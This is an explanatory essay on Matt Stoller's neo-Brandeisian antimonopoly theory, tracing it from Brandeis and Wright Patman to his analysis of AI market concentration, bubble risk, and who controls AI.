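# Matt Stoller's antimonopoly view of artificial intelligence

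## What did Stoller take from Brandeis and Patman?

Matt Stoller (born 1978) is an American writer on monopoly and the research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group. He writes the newsletter BIG, co-hosts the podcast Organized Money and published a history, *Goliath: The 100-Year War Between Monopoly Power and Democracy*, in 2019. He interprets artificial intelligence using a theory of economic power he developed in that book.

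Stoller belongs to the neo-Brandeisian school of antitrust, which holds that concentrated private power endangers democracy as well as raising prices. He takes this argument about power from the school's namesake, Louis Brandeis, a lawyer whom President Woodrow Wilson put on the Supreme Court in 1916. His other model is Wright Patman, a Democrat who represented a rural Texas district in Congress from 1929 to 1976. Stoller treats Patman as an example of a politician who acted on Brandeis's argument, and he uses Patman's career to date that argument's political defeat to 1975.

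### The argument of *Goliath*

*Goliath* began with the financial crisis of 2008, when Stoller was a congressional aide taking calls from constituents who were losing their homes. In ProMarket's *How the Watergate Babies Released the Beast of Monopoly Upon America*, an excerpt from the book, he puts the losses of the American middle class between 2008 and 2012 at roughly $6 trillion. Meanwhile, the largest banks received bailouts and paid bonuses. Stoller asks why, after concentrated wealth had caused a collapse, leaders gave more wealth to the same people. He considers bribery, partisanship and a wish to protect the rich, but finds none of them sufficient. He attributes the response to ideology, arguing that officials of both parties had learned a version of American history in which nobody had seriously contested the power of banks, so they saw no alternative to rescuing them.

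Stoller then tells the history he thinks they missed. In 1912 Theodore Roosevelt proposed to regulate the new industrial giants, while Wilson, following Brandeis, proposed to split them up. Wilson won and began to do so, but the First World War interrupted him, and in the 1920s power returned to financiers under Andrew Mellon, the Treasury secretary. The New Deal broke up big banks and utility holding companies and restrained chain stores, and decades of competition and broad prosperity followed. From the 1970s a new political generation removed these restraints. Concentration returned, and Stoller blames it for the public anger that helped elect Donald Trump. *Is Anti-Monopolism Enough?*, Gabriel Winant's hostile review in The Nation, describes this account as something like a theory of history in which monopoly and democracy are permanently opposed.

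### Brandeis on bigness and bankers

Brandeis (1913) made the case against the bankers in *Other People's Money*, a book that began as a series of magazine articles. He described how a few investment banks had come to control much of American industry. A banker took a seat on a railroad's board, the railroad issued bonds to buy other companies, and the banker's firm sold the bonds for a commission, so the firm was on both sides of the deal.

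Brandeis's main example was the New York, New Haven and Hartford Railroad. Its capital liabilities grew from $25 million in 1892, when J. P. Morgan joined its board, to almost $426 million in 1913. Yet its line was 20 miles shorter in 1913 than in 1899. The railroad spent more than $200 million of the increase on securities of about 121 other companies, including railroads, steamship lines and gas works. Independent or local bankers had financed many of these companies, but after the purchases their financing went through Morgan's bank. Brandeis thought this loss of independence harmed the public more than the commissions did.

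Brandeis's objection at this stage was narrower than the phrase "curse of bigness" suggests. He wrote that size could become "noxious" because of how a firm attained or used it, and he blamed combinations of firms far more than natural growth. In *Trusts and Efficiency*, a 1912 article for Collier's Weekly, he stressed that the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, did not prohibit mere size.

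Twenty years later, Brandeis went further in a dissent over a Florida law. To protect independent retailers, Florida had imposed a licence fee of $5 a year on a single shop and higher fees on each additional one. Thirteen corporations sued, and the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, replied that doing business as a corporation is a privilege, which a state may grant, limit or refuse. States had limited it for most of the nineteenth century. New York, for example, capped the capital of business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. According to Brandeis, the leading states dropped such caps to keep revenue, not because they had come to think the caps were wrong. New Jersey and other states were selling charters on easier terms, and companies were incorporating there instead. He called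 the outcome a "Frankenstein monster" that the states had created through their own corporation laws.

In the same dissent, Brandeis explained why he thought political liberty needs dispersed economic power. Some 200 corporations directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth, and a few hundred people dominated those corporations. Hundreds of thousands of employees and investors depended on decisions in which they had no part. Companies of that size could sometimes dominate the state that had chartered them, which left citizens able to vote but with much less power to govern themselves by voting.

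Stoller (2016) compresses this material in *How Democrats Killed Their Populist Soul*, an article for The Atlantic. He lists turning "independent tradesmen into clerks" among the things chain stores could do, but Brandeis used those words to describe what the citizens of Florida may have believed, and added that the wisdom of their law was not for the Court to judge. Stoller also quotes Brandeis as saying that Americans may have democracy or concentrated wealth but not both. The journalist Jonathan Chait (2026), in *The Antitrust Theory of Everything*, notes that there is no evidence Brandeis said it. The theory does not depend on the quotation, since the dissent makes much the same argument at length.

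### Patman, from Mellon to 1975

Patman, a former tenant cotton farmer, arrived in Washington in 1929. He supported First World War veterans who wanted their pensions paid early, which the Hoover administration refused, and in 1932 he tried to impeach Mellon. Stoller credits him with driving Mellon from office. Stoller also reports that Brandeis and Patman became friends, and that Brandeis secretly drafted chain-store legislation for Patman while a sitting justice.

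The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 forbids sellers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods where the difference may harm competition. A seller can defend a lower price mainly by showing that the favoured buyer costs less to supply or that the price matches a competitor's offer.

Suppose a cannery sells tomatoes to a small grocer at $1.00 a tin and to a chain store across the street at 80 cents. The chain can charge shoppers 95 cents and keep 15 cents a tin. If the grocer matches that price, he loses 5 cents a tin. If delivering to the chain by the truckload saves the cannery 6 cents a tin, the cannery may charge the chain 94 cents. The other 14 cents of the discount comes from the chain's bargaining power, and the Act forbids it unless a rival cannery had offered the chain the same price. The forbidden discount would have made tomatoes cheaper for shoppers. Patman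 put the grocer's chance to compete ahead of that lower price, and much of the later debate about antitrust is about that choice.

Patman chaired the House Banking and Currency Committee, where he investigated large banks and opposed their mergers. In January 1975, seventy-five new Democrats entered the House. Many were young opponents of the Vietnam War, and the press called them the Watergate Babies. Chairmanships had been assigned by length of service, a rule that Southern chairmen had used to block civil rights bills. Reformers secured a vote of all House Democrats on each chairman, and Patman, at 81, lost his chairmanship by a wide margin.

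Stoller reads the vote as the moment the party gave up its suspicion of finance. He argues that Patman's bank-friendly colleagues on the committee organised the revolt and that the newcomers did not understand what they were doing. His own reporting also supports a more ordinary explanation. Bob Carr, a member of the class of 1975, told him that the main charge against Patman was incompetence, and the reform group Common Cause agreed. Patman had also voted for the war. But the newcomers did consider his economics outdated. The American Prospect's review of *Goliath* (2019) says they saw him as an anachronism who idealised small business and the family farm.

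Patman's record on race was another reason to want him gone. In an interview with ProMarket, Stoller says Patman was a segregationist in the 1950s, but denies that he was personally racist and repeats Patman's excuse that he would have lost his seat if he had voted against segregation. Winant finds this unconvincing. Patman was one of five Texas Democrats in the House who signed the 1956 Southern Manifesto against school desegregation, while seventeen refused.

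### Why antitrust retreated

Stoller argues that with Patman gone, nobody in the party could answer a new set of ideas. Some came from the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers around the University of Chicago who distrusted government intervention in markets. George Stigler held that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. The lawyer Robert Bork argued that a monopoly lasts only if it is more efficient than its rivals, because otherwise investors would fund a competitor.

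The consumer welfare standard came from this work and has dominated US courts since the late 1970s. It judges business conduct mainly by how it affects consumers through price, output and quality. Under this test, the chain's 80-cent tomatoes look like a benefit as long as shoppers share in the saving. The grocer's disappearance matters only if it later leads to higher prices, less choice or worse goods. In Stoller's view, the new test changed the law's purpose from protecting citizens' self-government to supplying them with cheap goods.

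Stoller gives the left an equal share of the blame, which is the most distinctive part of his account. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith taught that big business was here to stay and that big government and big unions could balance it. He praised A&P, the grocery chain that Patman had fought, for its low prices. Lester Thurow, another economist, then made Bork's and Galbraith's ideas acceptable to younger Democrats. Jimmy Carter deregulated airlines, trucking and banking. Ronald Reagan adopted Bork's view of antitrust as policy and met no organised opposition. Under Bill Clinton, the Democratic platform did not mention monopoly for the first time since 1880.

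Historians dispute both halves of this story. According to *History and Turning the Antitrust Page* (2021), an essay on the New Brandeisians that cites *Goliath*, enforcement in the supposed golden age was uneven. Lyndon Johnson commissioned a report that recommended breaking up entrenched oligopolies, then declined to release it. In the 1970s, the budget and staff of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division grew under both Gerald Ford and Carter, which fits poorly with Stoller's claim that the class of 1975 relaxed the antitrust laws within five years. The essay puts more weight on foreign competition and on distrust of government, which rose from 32 percent of the public in 1964 to 67 percent in 1980. It treats the Chicago School as one cause among several.

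Winant makes a more fundamental objection, directed at Stoller himself. He argues that the prosperous economy of the 1950s and 1960s relied on oligopolies such as US Steel, which could afford high wages because they faced little competition and paid them because unions forced them to. If he is right, Stoller has credited antitrust with gains that organised labour won from big firms.

### The premise: law shapes markets

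All of this rests on the premise that industries become concentrated through political choices and that technology does not dictate the result. Stoller states the first part outright. He attributes the 2008 crisis to forty years of such choices and rejects what he calls "inevitabilism", whether it comes from people who condemn capitalism or from people who celebrate it. The second part follows from his rejection of two beliefs that leave citizens with nothing to decide. He ascribes to Galbraith and others the belief that businesses simply evolve into large natural monopolies, and to the Clinton administration the belief that new technology and market forces would break up monopolies on their own.

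Brandeis's history of the corporation is the best evidence for the premise. Legislatures once capped the size of companies, then removed the caps, and much larger companies followed. This shows that law can permit or prevent bigness, but not why firms wanted to grow, which technology may well help explain. In *Antitrust Populism*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) compares French restaurants with aircraft makers. Aircraft makers are far larger because building aircraft gets cheaper per unit at scale, and no anticompetitive conduct is needed to explain the difference. The comparison is consistent with a moderate form of the premise, in which technology limits how small an efficient firm can be and law strongly influences how far beyond that size firms grow, what they may buy and whom they must serve. It contradicts a stronger form, in which law could give any industry any structure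 at little cost.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to a policy against large firms is that they are often more efficient. Herbert Hovenkamp points out that economists who studied the trusts in the early 1900s often found that they had lower costs, lower prices and better quality than smaller firms. He argues that a policy against size would therefore raise prices, and would also hurt workers, since firms that sell less hire fewer people. He is criticizing "antitrust populists" in general, and links to *Goliath* only as an example.

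Wu (2018), the legal scholar who revived the phrase "the curse of bigness", quotes Brandeis's reply that a business may be "too big to be efficient" without being a monopoly. Brandeis's proof was the New Haven railroad. The socialist Daniel DeLeon (1912), in *Brandeis and Efficiency*, called this half of the truth. He agreed that some large firms are wasteful, but said the question is whether small ones could produce what progress requires. The answer differs from industry to industry, so neither side is right in general.

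Neo-Brandeisians can reply, without relying on any claim about costs, that cheap goods are not worth political subjection. This reply assumes that larger firms have more political power, a link that Erik Hovenkamp calls empirically unsupported in *Economics or Populism?* (2026). He argues that small firms can pool their influence through trade associations, and that campaign finance law is a better tool against the political power of business. Patman's career gives this argument some support, since small merchants and farmers organised against A&P and obtained a federal statute. Hovenkamp's argument does not address Brandeis's other concern, that employees, suppliers and towns depend on decisions made elsewhere.

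Another complaint is that the movement blames monopoly for too many problems. Chait directs it at Barry Lynn, who heads the Open Markets Institute, where Stoller once worked. Lynn has written that monopoly causes "just about every ill in our society today" and listed racism and attacks on abortion rights among its effects. Chait answers that Walmart, an early target of Lynn's, lost market share to Amazon and others without government action.

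The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, builds on Chait's article. Smith had argued for years that market power was harming the economy, and he still favours stronger antitrust in some industries. He reports that economists disagree about whether markups, the gap between prices and costs, have risen much, and that several studies find employers less concentrated in local labour markets than they were decades ago. He also faults the movement for attacking grocers and health insurers, because their profit margins are thin and he thinks a company that makes little profit does not control its market.

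That last step assumes that harm is measured by consumer welfare. A chain that passes its whole discount on to shoppers earns a thin margin and still ruins independent grocers, which is the case Patman legislated for. But if neither high prices nor high profits are necessary signs of excessive power, the movement needs another measure, and Herbert Hovenkamp complains that it has not supplied one.

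The Open Markets Institute replied to Chait that economists generally accept that government policy shapes markets, so policy should protect liberty and democracy. The reply defends the premise but not Lynn's list of social ills. The institute later said in *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic* that Chait had misrepresented its work and left out essential facts.

Little of this is aimed at Stoller. Smith mentions him as a better-known figure than Lynn, and again for his post "An Abundance of Sleaze", which attacks liberals who want to loosen building rules. Smith cites the post as an example of treating opponents as corporate hirelings, a criticism of how Stoller argues rather than of his theory. The single-cause objection to Stoller comes from Winant, who asks what would stop greedy men from undoing the next set of antitrust laws as they undid the last, if monopoly is purely a matter of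 choice. Stoller's answer, in the interview with ProMarket, is that nothing guarantees the laws would last and that the outcome is "up to us".

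## Is the AI industry a monopoly, a bubble or a competitive market?

Stoller applied his theory of economic power to the AI boom in October 2025, the week China announced new controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in chips and other electronics. His article, "Will the Trade War Pop the AI Bubble?", opened an issue of BIG's *Monopoly Round-Up*. It treats American spending on AI as a bubble and links the bubble to the small number of companies that decide where the country's profits go. Whether AI is a bubble and whether it is a monopoly need separate tests, because investors can overpay for shares in a competitive industry or pay a fair price for shares in a monopoly.

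### Stoller's account of the boom

Stoller grants that AI is a "genuine technological innovation" but objects to the pattern of investment around it. He argues that a concentrated set of firms controls profits in the US economy, and that a few people at those firms have bet their money, "and thus America's chips", on a large build-out of data centers.

His example is Meta. Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook because he believed virtual reality would be the next computing platform, and the company then spent $45 billion on it, mostly at a loss. Social networking still earned all of Meta's profit. Zuckerberg's net worth doubled anyway, to more than $200 billion, and investors did not object. The example suggests how concentration could cause a bubble. A company with strong rivals would probably have run short of money or fallen behind them after such a mistake, but Meta could keep paying for it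 from a business that few others could challenge.

Stoller also writes that the AI bubble is "holding up the U.S. economy". Figures from that autumn support this claim. NextDraft's *Chips and Dips* quotes a Financial Times article saying that AI companies had produced 80 percent of the year's gains in US stocks. The journalist Derek Thompson, quoted in Political Wire's *How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (2025), put the year's spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion.

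Stoller says that China has a monopoly on the rare earths used in every major technology, and that its new controls explicitly covered those used for high-end semiconductors. China could therefore decide "whether Americans can continue to build AI data centers". In his account, US growth depends on these data centers, which need chips made with materials that China can refuse to sell. The trade war has not stopped construction so far. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans that add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026.

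Stoller returned to the subject on Organized Money, the podcast he hosts with the journalist David Dayen. In *The AI Bubble*, they interviewed the financial writer Herb Greenberg. The episode's description raises the question of why the same companies keep appearing in "increasingly circular arrangements", and its subtitle compares the boom to subprime lending rather than to the dot-com years. The description of a second episode in late 2025, *The AI Bubble Everyone Wants To Pop*, includes complaints about "little revenue" and arcane financing. These phrases express the programme's view and are not attributed to either host.

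The guests on the second episode were Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, who had written a paper on data-center finance called *Bubble or Nothing*, and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute. The institute is a research group that puts more weight on power than on the risk of a crash. Its *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can afford short-term losses and will probably gain no matter which AI products succeed, because developers need more and more computing from them.

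*Big Tech & AI* (Belshaw, 2026) quotes a later article by Stoller, which is about the failure to enforce existing laws against AI companies rather than about investment.

### Chips and cloud computing

The AI supply chain has four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and the products that reach users. When Stoller refers to firms "controlling profits in the economy," he does not specify which layer he means, and the layers differ a great deal.

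Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI industry. Bloomberg's *How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History* puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators, the chips that run models, at around 92 percent. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, a publication of the Open Markets Institute, puts it at about 85 percent. Nvidia's prices are consistent with either figure. FitzGerald reports an estimate that its flagship chip costs $6,400 to produce and sells for up to $40,000. That gap overstates the profit on each chip because production cost excludes design and software, but Nvidia's company-wide gross margin is still 73.4 percent. Nvidia relies on SK Hynix, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. and the Dutch company ASML, whose positions Bloomberg judges to be almost as strong as Nvidia's or stronger.

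The main challenge to Nvidia comes from its largest customers. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon and Microsoft have designed chips too. FitzGerald doubts that this will help smaller companies. As of February 2026, other companies could rent Google's chip through Google Cloud but could not buy it. Developers must also tailor AI software to a particular chip, so switching is expensive. A start-up that leaves Nvidia for the TPU therefore exchanges one dominant supplier for another. The market has changed in that Google now has an alternative to Nvidia, but Google's customers do not share fully in the benefit.

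Google, Amazon and Microsoft together hold about two thirds of the cloud market. Their customers rarely switch, which can weaken competition among the three. FitzGerald cites a finding by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that fewer than 1 percent change provider in a year. All three companies charge for moving data to a competitor, and Microsoft charges more for its software when it runs on a rival's cloud, so satisfaction may not be the only reason customers stay.

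The cloud companies also own parts of their customers. According to FitzGerald, Google has 14 percent of Anthropic, Microsoft has 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Google therefore supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it through Gemini. Brandeis objected to a similar arrangement in railroad finance, where the banker who sat on a railroad's board also sold its bonds. In the book *The Rulers*, reviewed in Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026), the economist Cecilia Rikap argues more broadly that the three companies dominate start-ups, suppliers and research institutes without owning them, and draw knowledge from all of them.

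### Are AI models a natural monopoly?

The case for competition is strongest for models. Two neo-Brandeisian legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argue that AI has the cost structure of a railroad. They say that training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap, so one firm could serve everybody at the lowest cost. Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

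Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If the market wants a quantity Q, and two firms would split it into Q1 and Q2, the condition is C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion to run its models for users, and more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. If the cost of running a model rises in line with use, one firm would spend $6 billion, while two firms that split the users would spend $7 billion, because each has to train a model. This meets the formal definition of a natural monopoly, but the second training run adds only a sixth to the total cost and revenue covers it easily, so the market can support several competitors.

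Goldstein and Salib then argue that imitation is cheap, partly because better techniques halve the cost of training a model of given ability about every eight months. That alone would not allow the quick imitation they describe, since a copy would still cost about 59 percent of the original after six months. The more important reason is that ability rises slowly with spending, so a slightly worse model costs much less. If doubling a model's performance takes 1,000 times as much computing, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach about 79 percent of the leader's performance.

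Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, a weaker model that had been the world's best in 2023. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

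They also reject the comparison with social media, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the rest. User data mattered when models improved mainly by training on more human text. Now much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers. For this, a company needs engineers to build the problems more than it needs many users.

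Events since then mostly support the claim of rivalry. Goldstein and Salib count three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or "three and a half" with xAI. The lead still changes hands among the first three. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026, and three weeks later it ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google's newest release. In April, Olson's *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was losing consumers to Gemini while Anthropic squeezed OpenAI's sales to businesses.

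Imitation has also continued, largely from China. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to a congressional report described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report's Republican sponsors regard this as a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work. If Congress agreed, the ban would remove some of the competition that Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on.

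Many customers also appear to pay extra for the best models. The figure in The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* leaves out Google, so it overstates concentration among model makers, but it suggests that cheap imitators have taken little revenue from the two leading start-ups. The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* also suggests that customers will accept higher prices.

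Goldstein and Salib's conclusion that the technology does not force AI into monopoly fits Stoller's premise that concentration comes from political choices. He would disagree with them about remedies, because they think some market power may be useful as a reward for innovation.

### Has the predicted monopoly appeared?

*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes a wider case against the antimonopoly view. It argues that regulators have investigated AI for several years, yet lasting market power and demonstrable harm to competition "remain elusive". The centre also thinks AI should make regulators reconsider older assumptions about digital markets, such as the belief that holding large amounts of data keeps competitors out. Barnett (2026) similarly finds that the large platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers at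 each layer, and sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage. Bloomberg adds some historical support, noting that when earlier technology monopolies ended, it was largely because rivals overtook them, not because governments broke them up.

The argument is strong for models and much weaker for chips, where Nvidia has kept its share and its margins through several years of the boom. It also depends on what counts as harm. A court applying the consumer welfare standard would look for higher prices or worse products, and AI has been getting cheaper and better. A neo-Brandeisian would ask whether an AI company can survive without the consent of Nvidia or a cloud provider. Goldstein and Salib do not try to answer that question. They deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis and acknowledge that this excludes arguments about companies that operate at several layers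 of the industry.

Power may also lie in distribution, the last layer, because competition among models helps an AI company only if it can reach users. FitzGerald's newsletter reported in February 2026 that the European Commission had preliminarily found that Meta may have abused its dominant position by excluding other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp. Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) extends the concern to AI agents, programs that act for a user, and argues that they could concentrate economic and political power in a few companies. An agent that shops for someone, for example, also chooses which sellers that person sees. This part of the reply is mostly a forecast, while the evidence on chips describes the current market.

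### Is it a bubble?

In *Lunch Money with Paul Krugman*, Krugman describes a bubble as investment with no realistic chance of earning enough to justify its cost. He specifies that he means commercial returns, not benefits to society, so a useful technology can still be a bubble. Stoller's distinction between engineering and investment allows for this too. Thompson expects AI to crash and later change the world, as the railroads did.

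Whether the spending pays off depends partly on how competitive the industry is. Investors will recover their money most easily if AI companies can charge far more than their costs. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies have huge revenues but very thin profit margins, which would be good for customers but bad for shareholders who had paid for large profits. Their argument against monopoly is therefore also a reason to worry about a bubble. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* considers the opposite possibility, that the big cloud companies will extract enough money from everyone who depends on them to justify their spending. Stoller can consistently allege both a monopoly and a bubble, because profits from an established monopoly can pay for new data centers that lose money.

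The complaint about "little revenue" is out of date. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating loss was small by comparison, at $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic's future spending commitments should worry investors more. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing fast, but its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent.

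The largest technology companies have made a similar bet. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. A year earlier, Michigan Public (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that the companies' own cash would cover only half of their AI spending through 2028. The price of insurance against an Oracle default more than doubled in the autumn of 2025, after the company sold $18 billion in bonds and took out a $38 billion loan, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Expose* (2025).

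Falling costs make the outcome harder to predict. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If prices fall at that rate, a company must either sell 13 times as much of the same ability as the year before or offer something better to keep its revenue from falling. Anthropic's growth shows that companies can do this, but one with 30-year leases has to keep doing it for a long time.

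Concentration adds another risk because the same few companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns a stake in a growing company, though no outside customer has paid for anything. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) warns that such deals can make growth look stronger than it is, and that a revenue shortfall could hit all the companies at once. Rising valuations also increase reported profits. According to an analysis quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia recorded $69.2 billion in non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, raising the S&P 500's earnings by about 12 percent. A fall in OpenAI's valuation could turn some of those gains into losses.

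Nvidia's shares fell as much as 10 percent in November 2026 on reports that the board was preparing to oust the chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia board weighs Huang’s future as shares tumble* (2026). By November 20, after his exit, they were down more than 29 percent from the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Nvidia had reported strong results in the meantime, so the fall reflects concerns about its management as much as about demand for AI. The fall is better evidence for Stoller's point about dependence. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), reported that a bust would hurt the US economy, though economists disagree about how much. Many of them think a large drop in AI investment could cripple growth even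 if the AI market deflates without crashing.

### Who would gain from a crash?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, recounts that the crash of 1873 bankrupted more than 100 railroads and began a five-year depression. Tiarsmith also reports a Brookings projection that AI construction will take up a larger share of the economy than railroad building did.

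This could happen in AI. A developer that loses money needs new investors, and in a panic it may not find any. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have income from other businesses, already own stakes in the leading developers, and could buy a struggling company's staff, models or data centers cheaply. That would leave fewer competitors, even though nobody had set out to create a monopoly.

However, the large companies might not be able to buy. Some have negative free cash flow, and all three have long commitments of their own. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom to the fibre-optic buildout of the late 1990s and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could end up with the cheap assets. That would spread ownership of the data centers more widely, but it would not reduce Nvidia's dominance in chips.

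Princeton CITP's view is closer to Wheeler's. It argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are absent this time, with the possible exception of open-weight models. These models would survive the bankruptcy of the companies that made them, and newcomers could build on them, but the newcomers would still have to rent computers, possibly from the same three cloud companies.

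## Does it matter more who controls AI than what AI can do?

The control thesis holds that who owns and governs AI matters more than the technology's own properties. If it is right, citizens can judge AI policy largely by examining companies, contracts and laws, and need to know much less about how models work or how fast they improve. Stoller makes the case in scattered remarks rather than step by step. Together they amount to roughly this argument:

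1. AI is a general method that companies use in many industries, so it has no single effect on society.
2. In each industry, its effects depend mainly on who holds power there and which rules bind them.
3. Law decides who holds that power, and citizens can change the law.
4. The companies that build AI are trying to write the rules for it themselves.
5. Citizens should therefore care more about who controls AI than about what AI can do.

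### What Stoller has said

In December 2023, Stoller told POLITICO that AI is "a business method, not a product" (Robertson 2023, *5 questions for Matt Stoller*). He compared it to the wheel, which trains, cars and toys all use. He pointed out that there is no wheel regulator, because lawmakers write rules for industries or for general wrongs such as fraud.

Stoller's examples imply that AI's effects depend on who holds power in each industry, though he does not state this as a general rule. He recommended looking at the antitrust cases against Google to understand AI in search, since they would determine how machine learning reached the public and who could innovate. For health care he pointed to UnitedHealth Group's data, and for language models to Nvidia's market power and competition in cloud computing. He called "AI policy" a substitute for the "grubby work" of analysing markets and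 laws sector by sector. His premise about law and citizens is the argument of his book *Goliath*.

More recently, Stoller (2026) charged that AI companies want to write their own rules, in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, an essay first published in BIG. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10 percent. Stoller accused AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic", and noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which would make many of the people giving such warnings rich. The company went public on November 19, according to In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket*.

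Executives trying to engineer a panic would be unlikely to use a researcher who quit and denounced two former employers. But Stoller's premise does not depend on the accusation that they engineered one, because companies can sincerely fear their technology and still want to write the rules for it. Others in the antimonopoly debate share his suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's request for an antitrust exemption for safety talks between competitors as a "ruse".

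The conclusion that who controls AI matters more than what it can do is harder to find in Stoller's own writing. The plainest version comes from an editor, who wrote in a note introducing the republished essay that the real crisis is the failure to govern powerful people, not the technology.

### A strong and a weak reading

On a strong reading of the thesis, the technology's properties hardly matter, and a country that got ownership right could ignore them. On a weaker reading, they do matter, but who controls AI is the more important question for citizens to settle, partly because law can change who controls it.

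Stoller's wheel comparison leans toward the strong reading, but it assumes without proof that AI is like the wheel. Nuclear fission is also a general method, with uses in power stations, medicine and weapons, yet the United States has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission because radioactive material is dangerous in any industry. Whether AI needs its own regulator depends on whether it is more like the wheel or more like fission, which nobody can tell without looking at its properties.

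Stoller's other statements support the weak reading. He told POLITICO that AI "probably isn't overhyped" but that the policy debate was. In the 2026 essay he concedes that AI's capabilities are improving and that "some dangerous events have happened recently".

Other writers state the weak reading more directly. Talking Points Memo treats the power of language models as unsettled, but sees a very large difference between AI transforming society on democratic terms and on oligarchic terms. The AI Now Institute would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) imagines AI arriving in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when incomes and wealth were much more equal, and argues that today's extreme inequality will magnify the damage. His thought experiment changes only the society and not the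 technology, a comparison that would test the control thesis but can't be run in practice.

Owners also influence what AI becomes. Stoller told POLITICO that Google invented AI but the much smaller OpenAI deployed it, because big companies use only technology that doesn't disrupt their business. This is overstated, since Google was already using language models in its search engine, though it had held back from releasing a chatbot like ChatGPT. AI Now adds that the industry's belief in ever larger models suits the companies that control most of the computing power and data. If that is right, some features that seem inherent to AI are a result of who funded it.

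The same idea came up in relation to work when Dayen and Stoller discussed Cory Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* with him on Organized Money. Doctorow argues that people should use AI as a tool for labour, whereas Silicon Valley has promoted it as a tool to discipline labour. For example, a hospital could give its radiologists software that offers a second opinion on each scan, or it could dismiss half of them and have the rest quickly approve the software's readings. The software is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on who decides how the hospital uses it.

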